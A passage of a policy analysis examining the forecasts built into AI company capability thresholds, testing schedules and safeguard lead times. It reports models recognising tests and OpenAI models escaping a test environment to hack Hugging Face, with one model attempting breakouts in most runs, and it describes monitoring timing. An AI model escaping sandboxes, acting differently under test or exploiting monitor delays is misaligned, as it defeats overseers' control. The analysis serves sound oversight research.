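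Direct testing does not rely on compute to predict capability, but it works only if the tests reveal what a model can do. Fable 5.2's ability to recognise tests is a reason to doubt that they do. It also matters which model is tested. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on its index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. A rule that required tests only at release would have covered Fable 5.2 but not the stronger model the company was already using. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, which could allow them to test such models before release.

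## What company capability thresholds predict

A company that tests its models directly still must describe a dangerous ability before any model has it. These descriptions contain forecasts about how capable models will become, which dangers will appear first, and whether testers will recognise them.

### How the companies word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed wording. It tracks three areas and sets a High and a Critical threshold in each. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The table paraphrases it alongside version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy (February 2026) and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025). A hardened system has extra defences against attack.

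| Danger | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Gives people with basic training meaningful help to make known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human help | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make known weapons; a higher level covers new weapons | Helps actors with low or medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
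| Cyberattack | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems, or attacks hardened targets in new ways given only a goal | No formal threshold | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Compresses two years of past progress into one | Makes progress substantially faster than in the past, or fully automates a research team's work at similar cost |

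OpenAI's thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's thresholds for weapons and cyberattack depend on the harm that would follow. Expected harm also depends on how many people want to attack and how well others defend themselves. An unchanged model could therefore cross Google DeepMind's cyber threshold if defenders fell behind. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in an update to its framework that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest controls. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas.

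Setting no threshold for a danger is also an implicit forecast. Anthropic's policy depends on the company being able to manage cyber risk without a formal threshold. OpenAI dropped its persuasion thresholds in the second version of its framework. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, objects that a company must track risks "long before they become problems".

### Which danger comes first

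In its second framework, published in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even without safeguards, its most advanced models could not yet pose severe biological or cyber risks, but that models soon would. This forecast of capability level held up well. By OpenAI's own assessments, its models approached the High threshold for biology in June 2025, and in February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High for cyber.

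The framework also assumes that models will reach High before Critical in each area, with enough time in between to prepare. The order held for cyber, where OpenAI's first Critical finding came in September 2026, about seven months after that first High deployment. The three areas advanced unevenly. In September, GPT-6 Astra was Critical for cyber, High for biology and still below High for self-improvement.

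This order is awkward because cyber ability can undermine the safeguards in the other areas. OpenAI acknowledges in the framework that a model able to get past sandboxing (isolation from other systems) or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. A company can safely test a model for biological or research ability only if the model stays inside the test environment.

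OpenAI left the safeguards for Critical models undefined. In all three areas, it required a halt to further development until it had specified them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, pointed out this gap. The implicit forecast was that OpenAI could write the missing standard before it needed it, or could tolerate a pause in development while it did so.

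This was tested 16 months later, on August 18, 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach extending beyond its current framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the document because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI delayed some work while it developed stronger safeguards. But it was then setting the standard for a model it already had and wanted to release, which a threshold written in advance is supposed to prevent.

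### How much progress a fivefold test allows

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is the easiest to turn into numbers. A model can meet it by being a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI calls the leading indicator. A model can also meet it through the lagging indicator, by causing a generational improvement in models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The model must cause this speed-up "sustainably for several months".

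OpenAI says the purpose is to prevent new capabilities and risks from emerging faster than people can identify and control them. The lagging indicator can serve that purpose only if the progress OpenAI makes while waiting to see whether the speed-up lasts is safe. If research runs at s times the 2024 pace for m months, OpenAI makes as much progress as it would have made in s × m months at the 2024 pace.

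OpenAI does not define "several months", so the table gives two readings. The table also uses OpenAI's example of a generation that takes four weeks, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

| Wait before the trigger fires | Progress during the wait, at the 2024 rate | Part due to the speed-up | New generations of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 months | 12 months | about 3 |
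| 6 months | 30 months | 24 months | about 6 |

The implicit forecast is that OpenAI could build between three and six generations of models at this speed without losing control of them. The rule stops making sense if the first uncontrollable model arrives sooner. If it came in the second generation, for example, the lagging indicator would trigger too late on either reading.

According to its reasons for the High threshold, OpenAI expected to manage this by treating High as an earlier milestone, by which it must have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that a Critical model would need. OpenAI did not estimate how much progress would occur before the Critical trigger was met, so 15 and 30 months are calculations from the text, not OpenAI's forecasts.

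A May 2026 critique, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, estimates the accumulated progress at about three years. It takes "several months" to mean six and assumes that the pace reaches five times the 2024 rate and stays there. Those assumptions give two and a half years, so three is a generous rounding. But if the pace first rose steadily from one to five times the 2024 rate over two months, it would average three times that rate and add the missing six months of progress.

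Assuming a constant pace is probably too favourable to OpenAI, as acknowledged in the critique. Models that speed up research fivefold could help build models that speed it up further. If the speedup rose steadily from fivefold to tenfold over the six months, OpenAI would make 45 months of progress before the trigger fired.

The calculation matters less if the leading indicator works. The critique seems too quick to dismiss that indicator, a model already better than the best human researchers, as coming too late. A company that recognised such a model immediately could halt before several months of accelerated research had passed. But OpenAI has not explained how it would recognise one. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, includes sections on tests for Critical biological and cyber capabilities. For self-improvement, it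 lists a section on tests for High and another on "additional informational assessments", but none on tests for Critical.

### Anthropic's twofold test

The critique contrasts OpenAI's fivefold threshold with Anthropic's twofold one. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy measured progress in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. A model would cross the threshold if Anthropic observed or projected a one-year rise in effective compute equal to two years of average progress between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated that average at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was roughly a thousandfold rise in one year.

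Anthropic's lower multiple does not guarantee an earlier warning. If Anthropic had to observe the speed-up for a full year before acting, 24 months of ordinary progress would accumulate, which is within OpenAI's range of 15 to 30 months. The word "projected" matters because a company that can act on a projection need not wait the full year, though it then needs a forecast it trusts enough to accept the downsides of acting.

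A twofold change is also harder to detect than a fivefold one. The critique cites an Epoch AI estimate of how long algorithms take to double the efficiency of pretraining, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of about 1.8 on either side of the middle. If researchers compared two periods, each measured with that much independent error, the ratio between them would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.3. A true doubling could then look like anything from a slight slowdown to a speed-up of about 4.5 times. A true fivefold increase would look like at least a doubling, so researchers could usually detect it.

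The critique also suggests that even a fivefold speed-up might be within measurement error. The interval it cites does not support that on its own, but that interval is based on about a decade of models, and an estimate from "several months" of data would be much less certain.

The choice of measure can make an even larger difference. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell seven times faster after February 2026 than before, while Epoch AI's capability index has risen only about 90% faster since April 2024. By November, progress had exceeded a fivefold speed-up for many months on the first measure but had not quite doubled in pace on the second. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High for self-improvement that month, the first model it had released at that level. That rating is compatible with the framework, because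 the model itself must cause the speed-up and pretraining is only part of building a new generation. But OpenAI could probably have defended a different rating with a different measure.

The critique proposes a more definite trigger, under which developers would halt when an independent body found that a model's METR time horizon, at a 50% success rate, had reached two months. It estimates that this leaves roughly two years if the time horizon doubles about every 3.5 months. At that rate, the time horizon would grow about 116-fold in two years. Two months of full-time work is about 340 hours, so the estimate is right only if models start at about three hours. If they start at 16 hours, they would reach the threshold in about 15 months. Still, the proposal produces a forecast that others can check, unlike OpenAI's wording.

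### The biology thresholds and the grey zone

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for severe harm. By tracking a capability, it therefore explicitly forecasts that the capability can be measured. This forecast first came into doubt in biology, where tests could not show whether a model's risk was low or high.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied the safeguards for ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, to Claude Opus 4. It had clearly ruled out that its earlier models had crossed the threshold for helping people make weapons. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards without having concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. The safeguards were therefore in place even though the forecast that a crossing would be recognisable had failed.

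To get a clearer answer, researchers then ran a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). One group could use AI models and the other only the internet. Both attempted tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus from genetic material.

The main measure was whether participants completed the core tasks of the whole process. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. After pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as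 likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

That interval includes both a small hindrance and a large benefit. The trial is some evidence that AI models of mid-2025 did not let most novices do this work, but it does not rule out meaningful help. Few people in either group finished the process, so the main measure could detect only a very large effect. Company thresholds also do not specify how large an improvement counts as "significant" or "meaningful", so even a precise result might not have settled whether a model had crossed one.

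Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, has since judged that thinking in terms of a single "risk line" was a mistake. The trial supports his view. A model may help with growing cells but hardly at all with the rest of the process, and the danger depends on which step was stopping a would-be attacker. This kind of risk can rise gradually over several generations of models without any one model clearly crossing from safe to dangerous.

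OpenAI had a similar difficulty in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of whether the model could help novices, with cut-offs based on human experts' performance. Because the model refuses some biological questions, OpenAI also calculated an upper limit by counting refusals as correct answers.

| Test of practical laboratory knowledge | Cut-off | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
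|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed two of the four cut-offs on its unadjusted scores and three after the adjustment, which counted refused questions as correct. The way refusals are scored can therefore move a model across a cut-off. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested the model, excluded the refused questions instead. OpenAI believed that two of the tests might no longer distinguish between strong models. As a precaution, it treated Astra as High, but added that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

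The tests for Critical biological capability are even less settled. OpenAI used four tests of how well a model predicts the behavior of biological molecules or viruses, and Astra missed the cut-off on each. It came closest on a test of whether altered virus shells would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a cut-off of 0.600. OpenAI called the cut-offs preliminary and expected to change them. It based three of the four cut-offs partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

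These cut-offs are forecasts of what a dangerous model would score, and nobody has yet seen a model that could confirm them. OpenAI's definition of Critical also covers a model connected to laboratory equipment that makes a threat from start to finish without human help, which none of the four tests measures. Missing all four cut-offs is therefore moderate evidence that Astra could not help an expert design something new, but little evidence about whether it could make a threat on its own.

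### The dispute over Critical cyber capability

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Experts could not agree on whether OpenAI had already crossed its own capability threshold, even though cyber ability should be easier to recognise because an exploit either works or fails.

In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, Nolan (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought the unreleased model appeared to meet the Critical definition. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed on "a plain reading". But he saw room for dispute, because one part of the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels". The models might have to show they could take deep control of an operating system, and it was unclear whether they had. OpenAI did not directly answer whether the models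 were Critical.

That part of the definition also requires success against many hardened systems, which a single break-in could hardly prove. The alternative part, which is a closer match, requires a model to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. The July hack qualified only if Hugging Face was "hardened" and the strategy was "novel", but the framework defines neither word. The wording therefore allowed reasonable people to reach opposite conclusions even though they broadly agreed about what the models had done.

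A similar dispute had occurred in February. According to Nolan, experts said that OpenAI had not put the required protections against misaligned behaviour in place for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at High for cyber. OpenAI replied that it needed those protections only if the model could also act independently over long periods, which it said the model had not shown. On OpenAI's reading, the protections therefore depended on long-range autonomy, an ability that had no threshold. OpenAI lists it among its research categories, which include capabilities that it does not yet know how to measure rigorously.

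On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model that had not taken part in the July hack. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

The later determination came on September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra met the Critical threshold. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later. Astra was the first model OpenAI had designated as Critical, so the company had evidently not classed the models behind the July hack at that level, but it never explained how they fell short.

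OpenAI's main evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. Its experts supervised the model, Astra, for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. It broke out of the official release after another 12 hours. In a separate trial, it found a way to take full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

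The outside evidence was more mixed. OpenAI also published test results from Irregular, a security company. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

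The two sets of results are compatible if Irregular set a higher standard for "fully hardened" than OpenAI set for "hardened". A stricter reader could still argue that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. OpenAI therefore chose the interpretation that brought more obligations, which a company determined to avoid the label would not have done.

Some older tests were no longer useful by then. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published one, and used that instead. OpenAI suspected that Astra's exposure to old flaws had inflated the score, so it built a replacement test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. It also retired the two tests it had used to identify High capability, because models now scored too well on them. A company that must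 replace its tests this often cannot easily show that it held two models, years apart, to the same threshold.

### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

Defenders of these policies can reply that companies don't need a clear test if they add protections when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in 2025 without proving that its model was dangerous, and OpenAI restricted work on Astra 25 days before it reached a firm conclusion. Neither had to settle the meaning of "significant" or "all severity levels" first. The failure of the measurability forecast does less harm under such a policy.

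Acting on a danger that can't be ruled out works best when the response is cheap. As an invented example, suppose that safeguards or a halt would each avert $10 billion of harm on average if the danger is real. Safeguards that cost $10 million are worth having if the chance of danger is at least 0.1%, but a halt that costs $2 billion is worth it only if the chance is at least 20%. Being unable to rule out the danger is therefore a good enough reason for the safeguards but may not be for the halt. OpenAI's framework prescribes a halt at the Critical level unless suitable safeguards exist, so a company following it needs better evidence there, where the tests are least developed.

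A company that adds safeguards because it cannot rule out a danger also gives outsiders only weak evidence about that danger. It reveals only that it considers the probability too high to ignore, which could mean 2% or 80%. Outsiders cannot tell how close the next model will be to the threshold, or whether a company that reports no such doubt has a safer model or requires less evidence to rule out danger. The approach still depends on tests that can rule danger out. Without them, every model would require the strictest safeguards, and the threshold would have no further use.

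Another objection is that the company that decides whether doubt remains also profits from a release. Astra is some evidence against the simple version of this worry, since OpenAI announced a threshold crossing that its outside tester's results did not clearly require. But the finding did not prevent a release two days later, so it is little evidence of what the company would do if a finding meant shelving a finished model. A Critical rating can also attract customers who want the strongest tool for cyber defence.

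The objection is strongest for self-improvement. In OpenAI's results for Astra, outside organisations tested biological and cyber ability, but OpenAI ran every self-improvement test itself. Astra fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research. This left it below the cut-off for High, but OpenAI did not state the cut-off beside the score. The May critique found the same lack of outside testers in the report on GPT-5.5, and it recommends that independent bodies decide when a model crosses a threshold. Readers could see that the cyber evidence about hardened targets was mixed, but only because an outside company ran its own tests and OpenAI published the results.

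## The time allowed for testing, safeguards and compliance

A company that finds a dangerous ability in a model may need time to improve its security, train the model to refuse more requests or set up monitoring, and its models may keep improving in the meantime. A rule that allows time for this work, whether three months between tests or 18 months before a law takes effect, therefore contains a forecast of how fast AI will improve.

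### The lead-time formula

Suppose a company tests its models every D months and needs M months to build safeguards after a test raises an alarm. Its safety buffer, the gap between the level that raises the alarm and the level thought dangerous, is B doublings of capability. In the worst case, a model reaches the alarm level just after a test. The company finds out D months later and finishes the safeguards M months after that. If capability doubles every d months, it doubles (D + M)/d times in the whole period. The safeguards are ready in time only if that number is no more than B, which means

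d ≥ (D + M)/B.

If the company tests every three months, takes nine months to build safeguards and keeps a buffer of three doublings, the safeguards will be ready in time only if capability takes at least four months to double. If capability doubled every three months, the company would need a buffer of four doublings, so it would have to set its test threshold at a sixteenth of the dangerous level instead of an eighth.

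The formula follows from the definitions of its terms and is not taken from any company's policy. It assumes that the company keeps training while it builds the safeguards. If the company stops training as soon as the alarm sounds, M no longer matters and the condition becomes d ≥ D/B, or one month in the example. A promise to pause therefore replaces the engineering forecast with a forecast that the company will hold up a valuable project until the safeguards are ready. A company can also shorten M by starting to build the safeguards before any alarm.

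### Retesting intervals in the early policies

In the first versions of the three main company policies, each company promised to test again after effective compute had risen by a certain amount. If training compute grows 4.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold each year, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. Anthropic's own estimate was about 35-fold. The table shows how many months each company's rise would take at both rates.

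| Policy | Rise that requires new tests | Time at 13.5-fold a year | Time at 35-fold a year | Calendar rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2 times | 3.2 months | 2.3 months | As often as needed to catch any significant change |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 6.4 months | 4.7 months | Every 3 months |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 8.3 months | 6.0 months | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress |

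The calendar rules make the three schedules more alike than the first column suggests. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, it grows about 1.9-fold in three months, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind would normally have tested almost as often as OpenAI. Anthropic's fourfold rule would require testing before its three-month rule only if effective compute grew more than 256-fold a year.

But progress is uneven, and the compute rules mattered most during a large training run. In a 13-week run at a constant pace, the total compute used to train the model quadruples in the last ten weeks. A company that tested only at fixed time intervals could miss most of that increase.

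The policies differed more in their safety buffers. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer in 2023. A model that reached the alarm level just after one test would have used up a factor of four by the next, leaving a factor of 1.5, or just under two months of growth at 13.5-fold a year. Anthropic meant this margin to let training continue while its staff ran the tests. It was far too short for building new safeguards, so the company promised to pause training if the safeguards were not ready, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

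Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* left no such margin. It aimed for tests that a model would pass before it came within a sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a dangerous level. Because the tests were also that far apart, in the worst case a model would first pass them just as it became dangerous. Google DeepMind said it would respond to a pass by pausing development or deployment, or by adding other measures, such as more precise tests, to keep models from reaching the dangerous level without suitable security.

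OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) used forecasts as a buffer to allow time for safeguards. Many safeguards, such as stronger security, need "adequate lead time", so OpenAI promised to act when it forecast that a model would reach a threshold, as well as when a model had reached it. In one hypothetical example, staff discover a better way to prompt a model and project that cyber risk will become Critical within six months, once a new model finishes training. OpenAI then stops training that model until it has safeguards. A correct forecast makes a pause unnecessary if the safeguards take less than six months, but it doesn't protect against an ability that nobody foresaw.

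### What replaced the intervals

Anthropic kept its first testing schedule for about a year. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. At a growth rate of 13.5-fold a year, effective compute rises by about 2% in three days, so the delay hardly mattered. The longer interval had a larger effect because it allowed effective compute to grow about 3.7-fold between tests instead of 1.9-fold.

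The company also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques did not let it say with confidence how far a model was from the dangerous level, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. This failure was more serious than the missed deadline because, without a value for B, the company could not work out how fast its models could safely improve, and a longer interval between tests made knowing this more important.

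Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. The company aimed to finish each assessment within about a month. Its staff had to forecast informally how much the test results would improve before the next round, instead of relying on a fixed buffer. The policy thus made part of an implicit forecast explicit, although Anthropic conceded that such forecasting was still an open research problem.

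If safeguards were late, the 2025 policy allowed quick substitutes that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of a model's answers or moving its weights to an isolated network. Anthropic would still not train a model of equal or greater capability until it met the security standard. The substitutes reduced the time a released model would go unprotected, but the policy assumed that a fast and simple measure could match one that takes many months to build.

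The 2026 version of the policy replaced many of the firm commitments with goals and added Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and says the new version uses "scalable evaluations", with further work to check that they measure the right things. Automated tests can shorten D considerably but not M, which is usually larger.

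### The safeguards that Anthropic finished in time

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards show that a company can forecast lead time fairly well. In September 2023, the company expected its ASL-3 requirements to be difficult to meet and thought they might start to apply "in the next year or two". It first applied them to a model 20 months later, in May 2025.

Suppose Anthropic had waited for an alarm before preparing the safeguards and had then needed all 20 months. With tests every three months and a sixfold buffer, or about 2.6 doublings, it would have had to pause if effective compute doubled faster than every nine months. That rate is about 2.5-fold a year, far below any of the estimates above. Anthropic avoided the problem because it was already preparing the safeguards when it published the policy.

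Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, believes that without the 2023 version the company would not have become as good at stopping people from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized the filters that catch such requests largely because the policy required them, and many teams had to cooperate to build the filters into the company's products. For security, the company concentrated on a few measures, such as limiting how fast data can leave its network, which makes a large file of model weights harder to steal. Karnofsky is less sure that these measures were the best use of the effort, and worries that Anthropic neglected ordinary security work as a result.

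Anthropic also loosened its security standard shortly before it had to meet it. The standard had always excluded insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. On May 14, 2025, the company extended the exclusion to any insider who was either sophisticated or compromised by a state. Some staff had thought that even a skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, a goal Karnofsky calls unrealistic in the time available. The forecast that Anthropic could meet the standard within two years was therefore right for the final standard, but perhaps not for the one some staff had in mind.

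### The next level

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It put off the definition because it thought safety measures written too early would almost certainly be wrong. The promise relied on a forecast that experience with one level would teach Anthropic enough to specify the next, and that there would be time to build what it specified.

Whether Anthropic kept the promise depends on how one reads it. The more specific wording covered dangerous capabilities and the tests for them. By March 2025 the company had described two thresholds that it expected to require ASL-4 protection, helping state weapons programmes and dramatically accelerating AI research. Before releasing its first ASL-3 model, it tested the model against the weapons threshold and a lower research threshold, fully automating an entry-level researcher's work. On the broader reading, defining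 a level also meant specifying its safeguards, but the policy contained only a plan to add more information in a future update.

The 2025 policy also set a later deadline for describing the safeguards for each threshold. Anthropic now had to describe them "as soon as feasible", and at the latest before it trained or deployed a model that reached that threshold. It could therefore finish the description just before it needed the safeguards, whereas the original plan would have given it the whole interval between ASL-3 and ASL-4 to build the safeguards it had defined.

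In February 2026, Karnofsky reported that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of crossing thresholds of this kind within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once such a threshold was crossed. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in two years without pausing AI development, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

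RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, helps explain why. It describes five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Google DeepMind used the same scale in its 2024 framework.

| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Google DeepMind's rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None given |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | None given |
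| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Tighter limits on who can reach the weights |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Access only through specially hardened workstations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Almost no human access, with special hardware to protect the weights |

A company cannot reach level 5 sooner just by spending more, because it was not yet achievable and would probably require government help.

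Tests and alarms work badly for safeguards that take years to build, as the lead-time formula shows. Suppose, purely for illustration, that security at the highest level took five years to build. With tests every three months and capability doubling every four months, the alarm would have to sound nearly 16 doublings early, when a model had about one fifty-thousandth of the dangerous level of effective compute. No plausible test could detect the danger in such a weak model. A company therefore has to start work on these safeguards based on a forecast, or be willing to stop development for years.

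Karnofsky, one of the people responsible for the policy, did not think Anthropic should pause alone. He argued that competitors would carry on, and that a pause would look like crying wolf while the evidence of danger remained unclear. Both points may be right, but the old ASL-4 rule could work only if Anthropic strengthened its security quickly or paused for a long time. By 2026 Karnofsky estimated that the security work would take too long for the first option, and he did not expect a long pause.

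### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's response to its July security failure and to Astra, the model it thought might be Critical for cyber, shows how long some safeguards take in practice. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. The table combines OpenAI's announcements of August 7, August 18 and September 1.

| Work affected | What OpenAI did | What happened next |
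|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | Stopped these runs immediately after the Hugging Face hack | Restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work separately |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Paused it for two weeks | Resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
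| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Kept it on hold for longer | Restarted it on August 28 |
| Work with Astra that fell short of new security requirements | Paused it from August 7 | Still had a significant number of these workloads on hold on August 18 |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Held them back | Had not restarted them by September 1 |

A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release was also late by "a certain number of weeks". OpenAI said the cost and the delays to its research were great but did not give a monetary figure.

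At a growth rate of 13.5-fold a year, effective compute increases by only about 10% in two weeks. The hold on the largest run lasted longer, ending about a month after the hack. If a month were enough to build the safeguards for a Critical model, lead time would hardly be a problem. With capability doubling every 3.5 months, a company that tested every three months would then need a buffer of only about 1.1 doublings, or a little over a factor of two.

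That estimate of M is almost certainly too low. OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February, when it first treated a model as High, so some of the work was done before August, and some was still unfinished in September. OpenAI also decided itself when the safeguards were good enough, under a framework that had never specified what a Critical model required.

Some of OpenAI's evidence for going ahead concerned the model more than the pause. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help in its tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, imitating the conditions of the July hack, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI attributed Astra's better behaviour to several long-running research projects, so a company that began such work only after an alarm could not expect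 the same results within a month.

OpenAI also had much less warning than in the hypothetical example it wrote in 2023, in which staff predicted the Critical level six months ahead and stopped before training had finished. In 2026, OpenAI concluded overnight, from tests run over the previous few days, that it could not rule out Critical capability in a model that already existed. The High rating six months earlier had given it some notice, but OpenAI made many of the changes to its research systems only after two other models had escaped.

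### What the monitoring cost

The pauses were temporary, but the new monitoring uses computing power for as long as it runs. OpenAI estimated that it takes about 20% as much computation as the model activity it watches, though this varies widely between types of work. With a fixed amount of computing power, a company would therefore get about 17% less of the monitored work done. If its total computing power grew 4.5-fold a year, like the record for training compute, about six weeks of growth would make up the loss. The loss is substantial but much smaller than that from a long halt, so monitoring is easier to justify when the danger is uncertain.

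The system begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For models at least as capable as Sol, OpenAI requires the system for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools. Before the hack, OpenAI had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and left some training runs and other uses of tools unmonitored.

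This system also relies on an implicit forecast of how quickly a model could cause harm. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect a worrying action. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't. The model may therefore have an hour to act, so the safeguard works only if the model cannot do serious damage in that time.

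In OpenAI's laboratory tests, Astra needed up to 12 hours to take full control of a hardened operating system and longer to break out of a browser. An hour looks reasonable against those figures, but a model that already knew of a flaw could act much faster. The time a new attack takes will also probably fall as models improve, so an hour may be too long for Astra's successors.

### Legal deadlines as capability growth

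Laws also allow time, and their drafters usually choose the periods for administrative reasons. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, gives a rough idea of how much capabilities can change during these periods. A May 2026 critique of OpenAI's framework assumed that the time horizon doubles every 3.5 months. METR originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to early 2025. After t months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.5) at the faster rate and 2^(t/7) at the slower one.

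| Legal clock | Length | Growth if doubling takes 3.5 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 1.1 times | 1.05 times |
| Amodei's proposed wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next | 60 to 90 days | 1.5 to 1.8 times | 1.2 to 1.3 times |
| SB 53, from signature to start | 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
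| New York's RAISE Act, from signature of the amended text to start | 9 months | 6 times | 2.4 times |
| EU AI Act, from entry into force to the duties for general-purpose models | 12 months | 11 times | 3.3 times |
| EU AI Act, proposed postponement for high-risk uses | 16 months | 24 times | 5 times |
| Draft SAFE AI Act, before most measures start | 18 months | 35 times | 6 times |

No single figure is very reliable, because the results depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. Halving it raises growth over 18 months from sixfold to 35-fold, as the last two columns show. METR's tasks are also mostly in software, so they are weak evidence of ability in biology. A model that could do 16-hour tasks today would reach about 560 hours after a 35-fold rise, or more than three months of full-time work, and METR has few tasks anywhere near that long. A 35-fold rise in task length also would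 not make a model 35 times as dangerous. The figures show only that AI capabilities can change greatly between the drafting of a law and the date it takes effect.

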